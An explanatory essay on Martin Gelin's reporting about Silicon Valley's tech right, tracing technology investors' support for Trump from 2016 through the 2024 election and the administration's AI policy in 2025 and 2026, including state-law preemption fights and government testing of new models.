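# Martin Gelin's reporting on the Silicon Valley tech right and its alliance with Trump

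## Martin Gelin and his writing on Silicon Valley before 2024

Martin Gelin is a Swedish journalist and author who has worked in the United States for most of his career. In 2011 he became the US correspondent of Dagens Nyheter. *Evelyn Jones*, a Reuters Institute profile of a reporter at the paper, describes it as Sweden's biggest morning paper. Gelin's early books were about presidential politics and the American right. For several years before 2018 he also travelled regularly to Silicon Valley, the part of northern California where Google, Apple and Facebook developed.

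Those two subjects now overlap because some of the Valley's best-known founders and investors support Donald Trump. The term "tech right" refers to the technology founders and investors who came to openly support Trump or the American right. They include Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, as well as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, who both declared their support for Trump only in 2024. Andreessen is a venture capitalist, meaning he buys stakes in young companies. The term does not cover the industry's employees, whose politics have been very different.

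People explain the alliance in two ways. The interest explanation is that technology leaders side with whoever holds power to protect their business. The conviction explanation is that some of them support Trump because they share or shape the ideas of the new right, the nationalist and anti-liberal movement around him. Many observers accept both explanations. For example, Walker (2026), in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, a review of Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*, names libertarian billionaires and culture-war grievances as well as ambitions for cryptocurrency.

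Belief and financial interest are hardest to tell apart on regulation. Clingendael's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2026), a Dutch study of Silicon Valley's ideology, describes liberty in that ideology as freedom from regulation and democratic constraint. An investor who believes in that kind of liberty will ask for the same law as one who just wants lower costs. Andreessen has attributed his support for Trump to the Biden administration's plans for regulating AI. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* objects that his account obscures other elements in the move to the right.

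Timing is a better guide to whether tech leaders act out of belief. Those who follow power can be expected to support the winner after an election. Backing an outsider before the vote, in a region that dislikes him, is a business risk more easily explained by belief. Thiel did so in 2016, and *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness*, published by the IWM, a research institute in Vienna, calls him the only major Silicon Valley figure who did. Early support can still be self-interested, since backing an unlikely winner can bring large rewards. By the same account, Thiel now seems to enjoy the president's loyalty.

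### A correspondent on the American right

Gelin had written four books before he published one on technology, *Internet är trasigt* (2018), with Karin Pettersson. Its front matter lists the earlier books. They include *Det amerikanska löftet* ("The American Promise", 2009), which follows Barack Obama's road to the White House; *Barack Obamas kompromisser* ("Barack Obama's Compromises", 2013), a collection of articles from 2006 to 2013; and *Den längsta kampen* ("The Longest Struggle", 2016), which is about Hillary Clinton.

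The remaining title, *Den amerikanska högern* ("The American Right", 2012), is the most relevant here. This book of reportage on the conservative movement was shortlisted for the August Prize, Sweden's national book award. According to the publisher's description in BookBeat's *Den amerikanska högern*, Gelin traces a line from the conservative radicals of the 1960s to present-day right-wing populism. He reports on Washington lobbyists, Christian families in the South, libertarians in Las Vegas and vigilante patrols on the Mexican border. In the newspaper Sydsvenskan, the historian Lars Trägårdh praised him for refusing to write in black and white and for wanting to understand young Republicans' enthusiasm. Carlson (2022), in a Swedish political science journal, recommends the book as background to the American right's development and notes that it predates Trump's populist revolt.

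The publisher's list of people in the book includes no technology investors. A blurb doesn't name everyone in a book, but the omission fits Gelin's surprise when he wrote about the industry five years later.

The publisher reissued the book in 2018 with a new foreword that connects this history to the 2016 election. In 2019, Gelin and Erik Åsard, a professor emeritus, published *Hotet mot demokratin* ("The Threat to Democracy"). BookBeat describes it as a study of the return of right-wing populism in Europe and the United States, with Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Trump as its leading figures.

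Gelin's latest book, *Mjuk makt* ("Soft Power"), came out in Swedish in November 2025. *Author talk*, a notice from the Stockholm School of Economics, announced an English edition for 2026 titled *Rules of Attraction*. Soft power is the ability to influence others through culture, ideals or policies instead of force or money. Gelin argues that Russia, China and Saudi Arabia invest heavily in it while Western democracies treat it as a luxury. He regards the apps TikTok and Temu as channels for covert state influence.

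Gelin moved back to Sweden in 2024 after 23 years in New York, according to the Royal Danish Library's *Thought Leadership Stage*, the programme for a talk he gave in Copenhagen on 24 September 2026. Bokmässan's *Martin, Gelin* lists him as a participant in the Gothenburg Book Fair that same week. His current position at Dagens Nyheter is less clear. The Portobello Bookshop's *Martin Gelin* describes him as the paper's correspondent "since 2011". Mohrbooks Literary Agency's *Rules of Attraction* also describes him as its correspondent, but places him in New York, so it must predate the move. The Stockholm notice from 2025 lists the paper only among those he has written for. "Former New York correspondent" is the safest description.

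### The White House meeting of June 2017

On 20 June 2017, five months into Trump's first term, Dagens Nyheter published *The Technology Giants Put Their Principles to One Side* (Gelin, 2017; title translated), a short analysis of a meeting at the White House. The article begins with the guests, about a dozen chief executives and other leaders from companies including Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The White House had invited the country's leading technology companies to join the American Technology Council, a new informal body. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, led the meeting.

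The executives' tone struck Gelin. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet told Trump he was convinced that an enormous explosion of new possibilities would come under his administration. Tim Cook of Apple mentioned that many of his employees were nervous about changes to immigration policy, the only notable criticism Gelin heard. Breitbart News, a far-right site that Gelin calls Trump's personal propaganda platform, ran a headline about Cook, Schmidt and Amazon's Jeff Bezos praising the administration.

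Gelin contrasts this with the Obama years, when the same companies regularly visited the White House to discuss technical ways of making government more open and effective. Their leaders also promoted a liberal vision of the country's future then, and shared Obama's views on immigration, LGBT rights and climate policy. They wanted to be seen as leaders of a humanitarian revolution as well as businessmen. With Trump in office, they continued the visits but stopped promoting that vision. Gelin concludes that the meeting seems to have proved the industry's cynics right that the liberal principles were part of the marketing, and that executives put them aside when there was business to do with the government.

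In the article, Gelin cites a survey by The Atlantic in which not one chief executive at some fifty technology companies in California had voted for Trump. (The English translation leaves out California.) He also reports that about 80 percent of voters chose Hillary Clinton in cities such as Palo Alto and Mountain View, where many of the companies have their headquarters and many employees live. Judged by their votes, bosses and staff were on the same side in November 2016.

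After the election, thousands of employees demonstrated against Trump's climate policy and his ban on travellers from Muslim countries, while their chief executives went to Washington and praised him. The article supports the interest explanation because the executives apparently had not voted for Trump, so something other than shared belief must account for their praise. The obvious change between the autumn and the summer was that Trump now ran the government.

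Gelin's argument has weak points. Executives in a heavily Democratic region had reason to keep quiet about a vote for Trump, so a survey may undercount them. City results are also only a rough guide to how employees voted, since many live elsewhere or, as immigrants, may not be able to vote. More important, Gelin infers the motive from the behaviour and does not name a contract, tax cut or rule that any of the companies wanted. Cook's remark about immigration also allows a kinder reading, that an executive might accept the invitation in order to speak up for his staff.

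Gelin anticipates part of this, pointing out that nobody has to accept an invitation from Trump and that a coalition of HIV/AIDS organisations had just decided to boycott the White House. To him, the executives' loyal attendance suggests that they did not really mean what they said about their principles. The comparison is a little unfair, because Trump had already cut the coalition's funding, so it had less left to lose, while Apple and Amazon had a great deal. That perhaps makes their attendance easier to forgive, but it also fits rather well with the explanation that they acted out of self-interest.

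Gelin was not the only one to notice the change. A researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) recalls that a New York Times headline from Trump's first term, "Silicon Valley warms to Trump after chilly start", challenged simple ideas about California and the left.

The larger limit is that the article is hardly about the tech right. Cook, Schmidt and Bezos accommodated Trump without campaigning for him. Gelin mentions Trump's open supporters only in a single parenthesis, where he names Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Thiel, then on Facebook's board, as rare exceptions. (IWM's claim that Thiel stood alone concerns the 2016 campaign, so the two accounts need not conflict.) A poll of chief executives would also miss venture capitalists. The article therefore supports the interest explanation for the heads of the biggest companies but leaves Thiel's motives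 open.

### *Internet är trasigt*

Gelin returned to the distance between leaders and staff in *Internet är trasigt* ("The Internet Is Broken"), which came out in October 2018 and also reached the August Prize shortlist. His co-author, Karin Pettersson, had run the editorial page of the newspaper Aftonbladet for seven years and then spent a year at Harvard and MIT. The book is about half a dozen Silicon Valley companies and what they have done to democracy. Gelin and Pettersson argue that analysts of democracy's crisis had left the internet out, though both say in separate forewords that social media are not the whole explanation.

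Gelin writes in his foreword that he rented small flats in Palo Alto and Cupertino and went to conferences, informal meetings and product launches to learn what people at tech companies valued. Coffee with an employee often meant hearing what he calls small cries for help, about lost idealism and a nagging fear of making things worse. He found the leadership arrogant and not open. He admits that he once shared the dream of the internet as a tool for democracy, and that without the new digital platforms he would probably never have become a correspondent. By 2018 he saw no excuse for trusting Silicon Valley's leaders to repair the damage themselves.

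*Google, Facebook, and the Crisis of News and Democracy*, an English excerpt from Gelin and Pettersson's book, makes the case for that position most clearly. It opens in Stockholm in the autumn of 2017, where Richard Gingras, Google's vice president for news, had come to promote a subscription service to media executives. Peter Wolodarski, editor-in-chief of Dagens Nyheter, asked him when Google would remove the YouTube videos that Nazis were using to harass journalists. Gingras answered, "The law is the law," and said that Google could not judge what was real journalism.

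Gelin and Pettersson think this answer misses how Sweden works. Swedish law permits almost anything in print, and the press restrains itself through a voluntary code of ethics. Right-wing propaganda sites can stay within the law and ignore the code, and on Google and Facebook they look like any other news source. So a California company that checks only for legality removes the one filter Sweden had. This is a good example, but an odd one for a book that ends up favouring public regulation, because self-regulation had worked in Sweden. Publishers there, unlike the platforms, had agreed on common rules. Gelin and Pettersson also came from an industry whose business model, in their words, Google had severely undermined, and Wolodarski was Gelin's editor.

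In India the dispute was over infrastructure. Facebook offered to pay for mobile internet through a programme called Free Basics. Millions of people would get a limited set of services free, Facebook would own the network, and anyone who wanted the rest of the internet would have to pay. The Indian telecoms regulator banned the programme for violating network neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all traffic alike. In the book's opening chapter, Gelin and Pettersson describe a similar arrangement in Burma, where Facebook worked with a state telecoms company. The number of people online rose from 2 million to 30 million, most of them in effect using only Facebook. Extremists and the military then used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, and UN investigators later concluded that Facebook had played a decisive part in the violence.

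Maria Ressa founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines in 2012 and reported on the killings in President Duterte's war on drugs. Organised groups of online trolls responded with lies and threats of rape and murder. Ressa told Gelin and Pettersson that she was fighting both Duterte's propaganda and Facebook, which had no control over what spread on its platform.

Gelin and Pettersson then turn to regulation. Germany had begun to require platforms with more than two million users to investigate complaints about illegal content within 24 hours, with fines of up to 50 million euros. In France, President Macron had proposed requiring platforms to disclose who pays for political content and letting judges block misleading paid posts. Even Tim Berners-Lee, who created the web and generally opposed regulating it, now thought a legal framework might help.

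In the excerpt, which is about platforms and news, both authors say private companies should not write the rules for systems the public depends on, because owners and shareholders will tend to come before citizens. The excerpt does not mention AI, and this general position does not commit either author to a view on how to regulate it.

They also concede that regulation "is never easy to get right", but move on too quickly to the companies' failures. Facebook and Google may have been poor regulators, but that does not mean a state would be a better one. The only result Gelin and Pettersson report from the German law is that Facebook had to hire many more moderators, which shows that a law can change what a company does, but not that harassment fell or that lawful speech survived. Their Philippine example is the most awkward for their argument, because a public authority with power over online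 content there might well have answered to Duterte, and Rappler would have been an early target. The Indian decision is a stronger precedent, since the regulator ruled on the terms on which Facebook could offer access and did not have to judge what anyone posted.

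## The 2024 election and the technology investors who backed Trump

In 2017, Gelin mentioned Thiel's support for Trump in a parenthesis, as a rare exception among technology leaders. By the summer of 2024, Musk, Andreessen and several other prominent investors had joined Thiel in backing Trump. It is unclear how Gelin explains this change. When he wrote his 2017 and 2018 work, most of these investors had not yet backed Trump. His book *The White Storm* (2025) is about American racism, which its publisher's description presents as a worse threat to the country than any foreign despot. The investors' own actions and statements are better evidence of their motives than Gelin's work.

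### Thiel and Vance

JD Vance owes much of his political career to Thiel. Before entering politics, he worked at Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms. When Vance ran for the Senate in Ohio in 2022, Thiel gave 15 million dollars to Protect Ohio Values, a super PAC that supported him. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election but cannot give money to a candidate. Munn (2025), in *Libertarian tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance*, calls this a staggering contribution to a single Senate race and looks for Thiel's influence in Vance's speeches as well as his finances.

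Besides money, Vance needed the approval of Trump, whom he had harshly criticized in 2016. By 2022, a Republican could hardly win a nomination in Ohio without Trump's backing. Thiel introduced the two men in 2021 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, according to *Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies is infiltrating Donald Trump's White House* (Mathews, 2024). Trump endorsed Vance the following spring, shortly before the primary, which Vance won.

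Conviction seems to explain Thiel's support for Trump better than business interest does. In a 2009 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. In August 2024 Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, backed the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, and said Thiel's support for Trump had made it harder to get things done, Fortune reported. Karp may have had his own reasons for saying so, but his remark suggests that Thiel did not back Trump to help the company.

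In April 2023, Reuters reported that Thiel, previously a donor, would not fund candidates in the 2024 elections. Silverman (2024), in *He Hates Democracy and Wants To Cheat Death*, writes that he refused Trump a donation. Someone who wanted to buy favour with the likely nominee would presumably have agreed, though Thiel perhaps had less need of that favour because he already had a former employee in the Senate.

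Silverman's description of Vance as an "extension" of Thiel is too strong. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, points out that Vance also had a financial relationship with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, while calling for Google to be broken up. Third Way can't tell whether Vance supports antitrust action against the largest technology companies out of principle or self-interest, since it fits both his allies' views and their investments. The same problem makes it hard to judge the motives of the technology investors who backed Trump.

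### The summer of 2024

On 6 June 2024, David Sacks, an entrepreneur and investor who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that reportedly raised about $12 million. In the following weeks, Sacks, Thiel and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir, repeatedly called Trump to urge him to choose Vance as his running mate. *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*, a newspaper report reposted by Reader Supported News, bases its account of the calls on three anonymous sources. According to the report, Vance's backers saw him as their emissary in Washington. They believed that government and entrenched corporations, from Google to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, stifle innovation, and that start-ups are the solution.

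On 13 July a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him within the hour. Trump announced Vance as his running mate on 15 July. The next day Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said they would support him too. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Tarnoff (2024) also reports donations from the investors Joe Lonsdale, Doug Leone and Shaun Maguire. Tarnoff writes that Trump had always had some admirers in the Northern California technology industry, but that there appeared to be more of them this time.

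Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley*, published on 17 July 2024, presents this support as coming after the shooting and the choice of Vance. That is right for the public endorsements but misleading about the causes. Sacks had raised millions for Trump five weeks before the shooting, and if the account of the telephone calls is accurate, some of the investors helped bring about the choice of Vance that supposedly won them over. The shooting may have made it easier for several of them to announce a decision they had already made.

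Musk soon became far more important than the others. His super PAC paid for much of the work of finding and persuading Trump's voters, which campaigns usually organise themselves (WBUR, 2024). The Federal Election Commission had made this easier earlier that year by letting super PACs coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates. According to filings with the commission, Musk spent more than $250 million on the election, many times what Thiel had given to support Vance.

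### The reasons the investors gave

Andreessen and Horowitz explained their support for Trump in a long podcast episode on 16 July. They objected to the Biden administration's approach to AI, its enforcement actions against cryptocurrency companies and its proposed tax on unrealised gains. They acknowledged that all of these affected their own business, and argued that what is good for start-ups is good for the country.

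The tax worried them because founders and investors often hold much of their wealth in shares they have not sold. An unrealised gain is an increase in the value of something its owner has not sold. If a founder's shares rise from almost nothing to 200 million dollars, the founder owes no ordinary income tax on the gain until selling them. Biden's budget proposed a minimum tax of 25 percent on the total income of people worth more than 100 million dollars, counting unrealised gains as income. The founder could then owe up to 50 million dollars without having received any money, and might have to sell part of the company to pay.

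This difficulty is real, but the proposal dealt with much of it. People with most of their wealth in assets that are hard to sell, as shares in a private company usually are, could have postponed the tax on those assets in return for an extra charge later. Congress was also unlikely to pass the tax. The tax was therefore a weaker reason to change sides than the investors made it sound.

Cryptocurrency was a more immediate concern. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets, had sued several companies in the industry, including the exchange Coinbase, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested early. The 2024 Republican platform promised to end this "crackdown" and to protect the right to mine bitcoin and hold digital assets privately. It also promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. According to another essay in The New York Review of Books,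 this part of the platform is enough to explain why technology moguls supported Trump after shunning him in 2016 and 2020.

The essay has a good point, though the platform may be as much a result of the alliance as a cause. Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, and by the summer of 2024 he had changed his mind about cryptocurrency much more than the investors had. A party that wants donations has a reason to put donors' wishes in its platform, which in turn gives those donors a reason to give more.

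Tarnoff looks for an explanation in the economics of venture capital. Rising interest rates had reduced the number of exits, the sales and stock market listings of start-ups through which venture capitalists normally get their money back. Pension funds and other large investors accept the risk of start-ups when interest rates are close to zero because safer investments pay so little. As rates rise, these investors become choosier, share prices of young companies fall and fewer start-ups can find a buyer. Venture capitalists are then less willing to tolerate regulation they accepted in better years.

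This helps to explain why the anger grew after 2022, but not why it should have been directed at Biden, since the Federal Reserve raised the rates. Vance was also not an obvious ally for anyone who wanted more exits, because start-ups are often sold to large companies and he favoured strict antitrust enforcement against those companies. Andreessen and Thiel shared much of his hostility to them, as Third Way notes, so they must have thought that weakening these companies was worth losing some buyers, or cared more about other things.

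### The White House meeting on AI

Andreessen and Horowitz met senior members of Biden's staff at the White House in May 2024 and were shocked by what they heard about a second Biden term, according to the Transnational Institute. Andreessen says the officials expected two or three large companies to develop AI under close government control and told the investors not to bother funding AI start-ups. Within two months, both men were supporting Trump.

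If the officials said this, it would have alarmed anyone who invests in AI start-ups or dislikes concentrated power. But this is one side's recollection of a private conversation, and Andreessen described it in detail only after the election, when he had an interest in showing that he had been right. He may also have mistaken a prediction for a policy, since many people in AI expected the cost of training large models to leave only a few leading companies.

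The Biden administration's public record fits Andreessen's account poorly. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. It did not require a licence or limit the number of companies. At the end of July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended against immediate restrictions on models that anyone can download, which many start-ups build on. Someone at the meeting may still have spoken carelessly, and a second term might have gone further, but the record suggests that the policy Andreessen feared was quite different from the one in place.

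Thiel and Andreessen already disliked regulation before this meeting. Third Way describes both as believing that AI will bring unparalleled benefits and that rules for it hinder innovation. So the meeting probably did more to settle Andreessen's decision than to form his opinion of regulation.

### Self-interest without deference

Gelin's 2017 article supports a version of the interest explanation based on deference to whoever holds power. Deference cannot explain why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump in July 2024, because Biden was then president. The reasons they gave were still largely commercial, as they wanted different rules and Trump offered them.

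They also took a smaller risk than Thiel had in 2016. Biden had done badly in a televised debate in June, many Democrats wanted him to withdraw, and Trump led most polls, so backing Trump in July showed little about the investors' commitment to him. Their behaviour after Harris replaced Biden and the race tightened is more informative. In October, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate to groups supporting Harris, whom he described as a friend. Friendship may have been his only motive, but the gift gave him a connection to both possible presidents. Musk, by contrast, spent more as the result became less certain.

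Musk's motives are the hardest to determine. His rocket company SpaceX depends on government contracts, and several federal agencies were investigating his businesses, so he had a lot to gain. He had also complained for years about the "woke mind virus", and he had said in 2022 that he would vote Republican. In Democracy Now!'s *Gilded Rage* (2026), Silverman, author of the book of the same title, says many of the billionaires are angry about the excesses of "woke culture" and about not having free rein to build the world they want, including in AI. The second complaint could also reflect business interests. When the San Francisco group Phoenix Project asked Silverman to choose between ideology, self-interest and self-preservation in its own *Gilded Rage* (2026), he said it was a blend, with Thiel among those who were ideological from the start.

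Conviction and self-interest probably both moved the group, but that explains little without saying which investor had which motive. Thiel's early and costly support suggests conviction, while Horowitz's double donation suggests self-interest. Andreessen falls somewhere between them, since his stated reasons are commercial but he seems to sincerely believe that obstructing technology companies harms everyone.

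### Whether Silicon Valley really changed

Some people doubt that Silicon Valley turned to the right at all. Harris won about 68 percent of the vote in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, down from about 73 percent for Biden in 2020. Well over a hundred venture capitalists signed a public pledge to support her. Even within Palantir, the chief executive and the best-known founder were on different sides. The economist Paul Krugman describes a narrower turn, by "a lot of the biggest guys" (Krugman 2025, in *Gilded Rage*).

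This objection is correct as a description of the region, and a headline such as "Silicon Valley backs Trump" is wrong. It matters less for political influence, because donations, unlike votes, do not count equally. According to UnHerd, Silicon Valley donated 60 times more to Hillary Clinton than to Trump in 2016. In 2024, Musk alone could overturn a ratio like that, even if the region's engineers did not change their views.

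Others say the alliance is real but not new. The Intercept's *Tech Billionaires Love Trump Now* (2024) traces right-wing politics in Silicon Valley back more than a hundred years. Becker (2025), in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, calls the embrace of Trump "a homecoming" and rejects Andreessen's claim that the Democrats drove him to it. In Zeteo, the journalist Gil Durán also disputes the usual story that founders drifted away from liberalism because of petty grievances or too much time online. He cites Thiel, who said that people with his views were too few to win elections but might change the world through technology, which he called an "incredible alternative to politics", without having to persuade anyone.

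Durán's evidence on Thiel is good, but he would need to explain why a man who had found an alternative to politics in technology then spent 15 million dollars on a Senate race. Perhaps technology turned out to depend on politics once governments began to regulate it. An old right-wing tradition also cannot by itself explain why other people joined in 2024. Andreessen supported the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012 and Clinton in 2016, so he seems to switch sides often rather than to have returned to an old allegiance. UnHerd takes this view of the industry's leaders in general, saying that they embraced Ronald Reagan's politics in the 1980s, then moved towards those of Jerry Brown, California's Democratic governor, and changed again when they disliked Biden's economic policy.

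Andreessen's own explanation is that the Democrats changed. He says the children of privileged families radicalised at elite universities, mainly because of the financial crisis and probably the Iraq war. By 2013, in his account, a typical new Harvard student regarded technology and capitalism as evil, and these students went on to work in the industry. He says the Biden administration then proved "far more radical than even we thought", introducing new regulations and enforcing diversity programmes.

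Andreessen's account is partly right. The Democrats did become more hostile to large technology companies after 2016, and the employee protests Gelin described in 2017 reflected a real conflict inside the companies. Gelin thought the workers were holding their bosses to principles the bosses had advertised, while Andreessen sees a revolt by radicals. But if young Democrats had already declared war on capitalism by 2013, it is odd that Andreessen supported Clinton three years later. The rules his companies might face changed more between 2016 and 2024 than the mood at Harvard did, which again points to regulation as a reason for his switch to Trump.

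Many of the most powerful people in the industry did not endorse Trump during the campaign but approached him after he won. At the inauguration in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon sat with Musk in front of the incoming cabinet. The Intercept (2025) also reported that Tim Cook of Apple and Sam Altman of OpenAI were in the audience. Bezos and Cook had been among the guests whose praise for Trump struck Gelin in 2017. Gelin's original explanation fits their return much better than it fits Musk's presence.

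## The second Trump administration and its AI policy, 2025 to 2026

Gelin's position on rules for AI is unclear. In *Mjuk makt*, he worries about TikTok because of the government he sees behind the app, and in 2018 he argued for regulating platforms because he distrusted their owners. Both arguments concern who controls a technology rather than what an AI system might do by itself.

His 2017 article raises the question of whether executives who praise a president in order to do business with his government get anything in return, and the policy record can help answer it. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* claims that Silicon Valley is getting everything it wants, at least until a backlash arrives. For AI, that should mean deregulation, the removal or blocking of legal duties on the companies that build or sell it. That describes AI policy fairly well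 in 2025 but poorly in 2026.

### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because an executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which any successor can cancel. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Agencies had to find and undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write a plan.

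The companies gained less from this than Trump's campaign promises had suggested. The main duty that lapsed was the reporting requirement, and the leading developers ran safety tests anyway. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Biden's order contained only two main kinds of regulation, both small compared with what Trump's government later put together. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let federal testers examine models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The testing office also survived, though the administration removed "safety" from its name and now calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

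On 11 February, Vance presented the new policy at an AI summit in Paris. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules on online content and data protection. Clingendael cites the speech as openly hostile to European regulation, and says that Musk, Thiel and Altman promote deregulation together despite their differences.

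Vance aimed one passage of his speech at companies like Altman's. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made much the same complaint about Biden's officials. The complaint has some force, since a big company can afford lawyers and testing staff that a start-up cannot. But almost all safety rules, including those for aircraft and medicines, burden small firms more heavily, so this is a reason to write rules carefully rather than to have none.

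The administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed more than 90 measures, on 23 July 2025. Most would help companies build and sell faster, for example through quicker permits for data centres and support for exports. The plan also favours open models, which anyone can download and run, and advises agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. Trump spoke at a White House AI summit the same day. In The New World's *Trump goes all in on AI*, the former British minister Damian Collins notes that many of the technology leaders in the audience had used their money and networks to help return Trump to power.

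Two parts of the plan don't fit with deregulation. CAISI was to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Trump also signed an order telling agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. This "woke AI" order gave suppliers a vague new duty. A company that only wanted lower costs is unlikely to have asked for it, but it addressed cultural complaints that Musk and others had made for years. It is one of the few measures that the conviction explanation fits better than the interest explanation.

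### The attempt to block state laws

Congress had passed hardly any law on AI, so by 2025 the rules that worried investors most came from the states. Colorado, for example, had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The industry's allies therefore turned to federal preemption, the constitutional principle that a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject while imposing few rules of its own, as it did with air fares in 1978.

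In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and one of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a weaker ban before turning against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Some of the 99 had supported the ban, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

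The bill would have removed the states' rules and put nearly nothing in their place. Supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable, especially for small companies, which is a good argument for a national standard, but the bill did not contain one. Many Republican governors objected, as did populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who disliked the technology companies as much as any Democrat did. Walter Russell Mead of the Hudson Institute describes the Trump coalition as an alliance between the cutting edge of American capitalism and American populism. The two sides disagreed on this issue, and the populists won.

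Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025, when he signed an order that set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and states with listed laws could lose some of their broadband money. In The Verge's *How Silicon Valley turned Trump into a fellow broligarch* (2025), Tina Nguyen writes that 2025 should have been the year Trump and the populist right humbled the big technology companies, but that they did not.

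The December order supports Nguyen's view, but it was much weaker than the ban. A president cannot preempt state law by decree, so the government's lawyers have to persuade a court, one law at a time, that a state has contradicted an existing federal statute or interfered too much with trade between states. States also kept legislating. California passed a law in September requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one later in December.

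Andreessen Horowitz would have been among the main beneficiaries of federal preemption of state AI laws. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than 100 million dollars to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules. The firm's founders had backed Trump for president, and their support gave them access to the White House. But a year later they still lacked a majority in Congress for preemption, the AI measure they wanted most, and had to spend heavily to pursue it.

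### Sacks, Musk and the limits of office

David Sacks had the most direct influence on AI policy of anyone in the tech right. Trump made him the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, a part-time post that let him stay at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, under ethics waivers. He helped write the Action Plan and pushed for the order against state laws. In October 2025 he publicly accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban and supported California's law.

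Sacks stepped down in March 2026, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that he kept his influence. In May, when Trump was about to sign an order on government testing of new models, Sacks was instrumental in getting him to hold off. The draft allowed 90 days for the review. Sacks dropped his opposition after the administration cut this to 30 days, and Trump signed the order in June.

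Musk had a bigger role in the government but a smaller one in AI policy. He ran the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which cut staff and spending across federal agencies. The Tyee (2025) describes the chance to gut the administrative state as his reward for helping Trump win. He left at the end of May 2025 and within days broke with Trump over the budget bill that contained the ban on state AI laws. Publicly, he objected to the bill's effect on the national debt. Altman, who had called Trump "unfit to be president" in 2016, attended a White House dinner for technology leaders in September, but Musk did not.

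Musk had never fully agreed with the investors on AI regulation. In August 2024, a month after endorsing Trump, he publicly supported a California AI safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz was fighting hard. His support is some evidence of sincere concern, because his company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, although it would have burdened his rivals too.

The quarrel with Trump seems to have done Musk little harm. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to 200 million dollars, the same ceiling it set for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government evidently still wanted what Musk's companies sold. By November Musk was back in the audience for a Trump speech at a forum in Washington. That same week Fortune carried a report that DOGE had quietly ceased to exist, well ahead of schedule. *Tech oligarchs in the US* (2026), Andrzej Kohut's commentary for the Centre for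 Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, calls the relationship a mutual dependence, in which executives have influence through the products and platforms they control as well as through their donations.

### Government control over new models in 2026

The policy changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws in software. Banks and hospitals can use such a model to repair their systems, but criminals can use it to break into them. On 2 June, Trump signed the order that Sacks had delayed, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes the order as narrower than many in Washington had expected.

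The order created a voluntary process in which a developer can give the government a new model for classified testing for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, which protects civilian networks and infrastructure, design the tests. The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Trump could not lawfully have created one without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

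Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked export control law, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not reliably identify its customers' nationalities. It restored them on 1 July.

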